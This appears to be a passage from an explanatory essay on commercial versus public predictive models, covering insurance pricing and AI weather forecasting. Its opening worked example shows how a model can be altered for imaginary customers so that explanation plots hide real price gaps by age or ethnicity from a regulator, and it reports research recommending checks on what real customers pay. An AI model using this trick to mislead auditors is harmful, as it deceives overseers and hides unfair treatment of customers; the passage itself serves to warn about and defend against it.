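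Suppose an insurer has 90 customers aged 50 who have driven for 30 years, and 10 aged 20 who have driven for two. It charges the older drivers $500 and the younger ones $1,000. To plot the price at age 20, the software changes every customer's age to 20, keeps everything else the same and averages the resulting prices. This creates 90 imaginary 20-year-olds with 30 years of driving experience. For age 50, it creates 10 imaginary 50-year-olds with two years of experience.

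| Model | Real price at 20 | Real price at 50 | Plotted price at 20 | Plotted price at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, based on age | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Altered for imaginary customers only | $1,000 | $500 | $550 | $550 |

The altered model charges imaginary 20-year-olds $500 and imaginary 50-year-olds $1,000. Both averages come to $550, so age appears to make no difference in the plot, although no real customer pays less. The same trick could hide differences between ethnic groups when ethnicity is closely linked to another factor, such as address.

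UNSW BusinessThink's *Beyond black box AI* reports that researchers made the method work on real data about car insurance claims and criminal offenders. They advise against using these plots to prove that a model is fair, particularly when the company supplying the explanation and the regulator reading it have opposing interests. Regulators can instead compare what real customers in different groups pay, which is how economists detected the gap in mortgage rates described earlier. Insurers can also use additive models that people can read directly, where these predict equally well.

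This research shows that an insurer could mislead a regulator, but it does not show that any insurer has done so. The link with competition is an assumption. An insurer with many rivals might be more tempted to keep a profitable but unfair price, but a monopolist would also want to satisfy its regulator without changing its prices. The recommendations apply in either case because they do not depend on the insurer's motive.

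### Weather forecasts from agencies and companies

Weather forecasting allows a more direct comparison, because public agencies and companies predict the same things and anyone can soon check the results. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental organisation, has long produced some of the world's most accurate forecasts by simulating the physics of the atmosphere. It also publishes ERA5, a detailed reconstruction of past weather, which Google DeepMind, Huawei and Nvidia used to train AI models that need far less computing power to make a forecast. In 2023 Google DeepMind reported in Science that its GraphCast model was more accurate than ECMWF's main forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures.

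The public agencies responded quickly. ECMWF put its own AI model into daily use in February 2025, alongside its physics-based one, and released it for others to use. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) followed in December 2025 with a system based on GraphCast, which a company had built using public data. Competition seems to have improved accuracy here, although the agencies would probably have adopted such a large advance from any source.

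A forecasting model can score well on average and still fail in dangerous weather. Models trained to minimize average error tend to smooth out extremes. When Storm Ciarán struck Europe in November 2023, researchers found that four AI models from companies predicted its path well but underestimated its strongest winds. NOAA, a public agency, acknowledged that the first version of its AI system was worse at predicting how strong hurricanes would become. Since agencies and companies share this problem, it probably comes more from how developers train and score the models than from the pursuit of customers.

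Weather forecasting was uneven across countries long before companies entered the field. Economists Manuel Linsenmeier and Jeffrey Shrader found in 2023 that a seven-day temperature forecast in a rich country can be more accurate than a one-day forecast in some poor ones. Poor countries have fewer weather stations and balloons, and tropical weather is harder to predict. AI models learn from records with the same gaps, so they may repeat the inequality. However, their low running costs could also help poor countries produce their own forecasts.

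WeatherBench 2, a public benchmark from Google, scores models separately for regions such as the tropics and Europe. Its global scores weight errors by area, so an error over empty ocean counts as much as one over a densely populated region of the same size. A developer who aimed only at the global score would have little reason to prioritize forecasts for the places where the most people live.

### Do public forecasters do better?

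Public forecasters' clearest advantage over commercial ones is openness. ECMWF shares its AI model and the data its competitors' models are built on, whereas outsiders learned about Zillow's offers from a leaked meeting and a lawsuit. But many public bodies also have customers. ECMWF charged for much of its real-time data until October 2025, and some national weather services sell forecasts to businesses.

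It is less clear that public forecasters are more reliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that better results than Epic's have been reported for several other sepsis models, including COMPOSER and Sepsis Watch, which university hospitals developed. This comparison appears to favour developers with less to sell, but it sets published results for those models against an independent test of Epic's. Epic's own figures for its first model were also much better than the independent ones. A fair comparison would run all the models on the same patients.

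Public forecasts have also failed badly. In 2009, an earthquake killed about 300 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila after an official had publicly reassured residents. A court convicted the official and six scientists of manslaughter, though appeal judges later cleared the scientists. Nobody can predict the day of an earthquake, so the failure lay in how officials described the uncertainty. An academic who studies infectious diseases told Rostami-Tabar and colleagues that poor COVID-19 forecasts could lead governments to make decisions that put more people in hospital. A health analyst described governments that overestimated demand for medical products, bought too many and had to destroy the surplus. These governments were not under competitive pressure. In the commercial sector, a Google data scientist told the researchers that bad demand forecasts had contributed to the collapse of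 the retailer Target's Canadian business, which lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores.

Public bodies also face pressures that companies do not. In 2025 the National Weather Service lost hundreds of staff to US government cuts and reduced balloon launches at several sites. Competition for customers did not cause this, but it weakens the observations that both public and commercial forecasts depend on.

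Who gets forecasts depends on whom the forecaster has a duty to serve. A national weather service has to warn people who cannot pay for a forecast, while a company can choose its markets. But the public duty usually ends at the national border, and it does not guarantee good data about everyone in the country. The same infectious-disease academic warned that public health forecasts may leave out marginalised communities because they are harder to reach. If nobody counts cases in those communities, an agency cannot calculate how wrong its forecasts for them have been.
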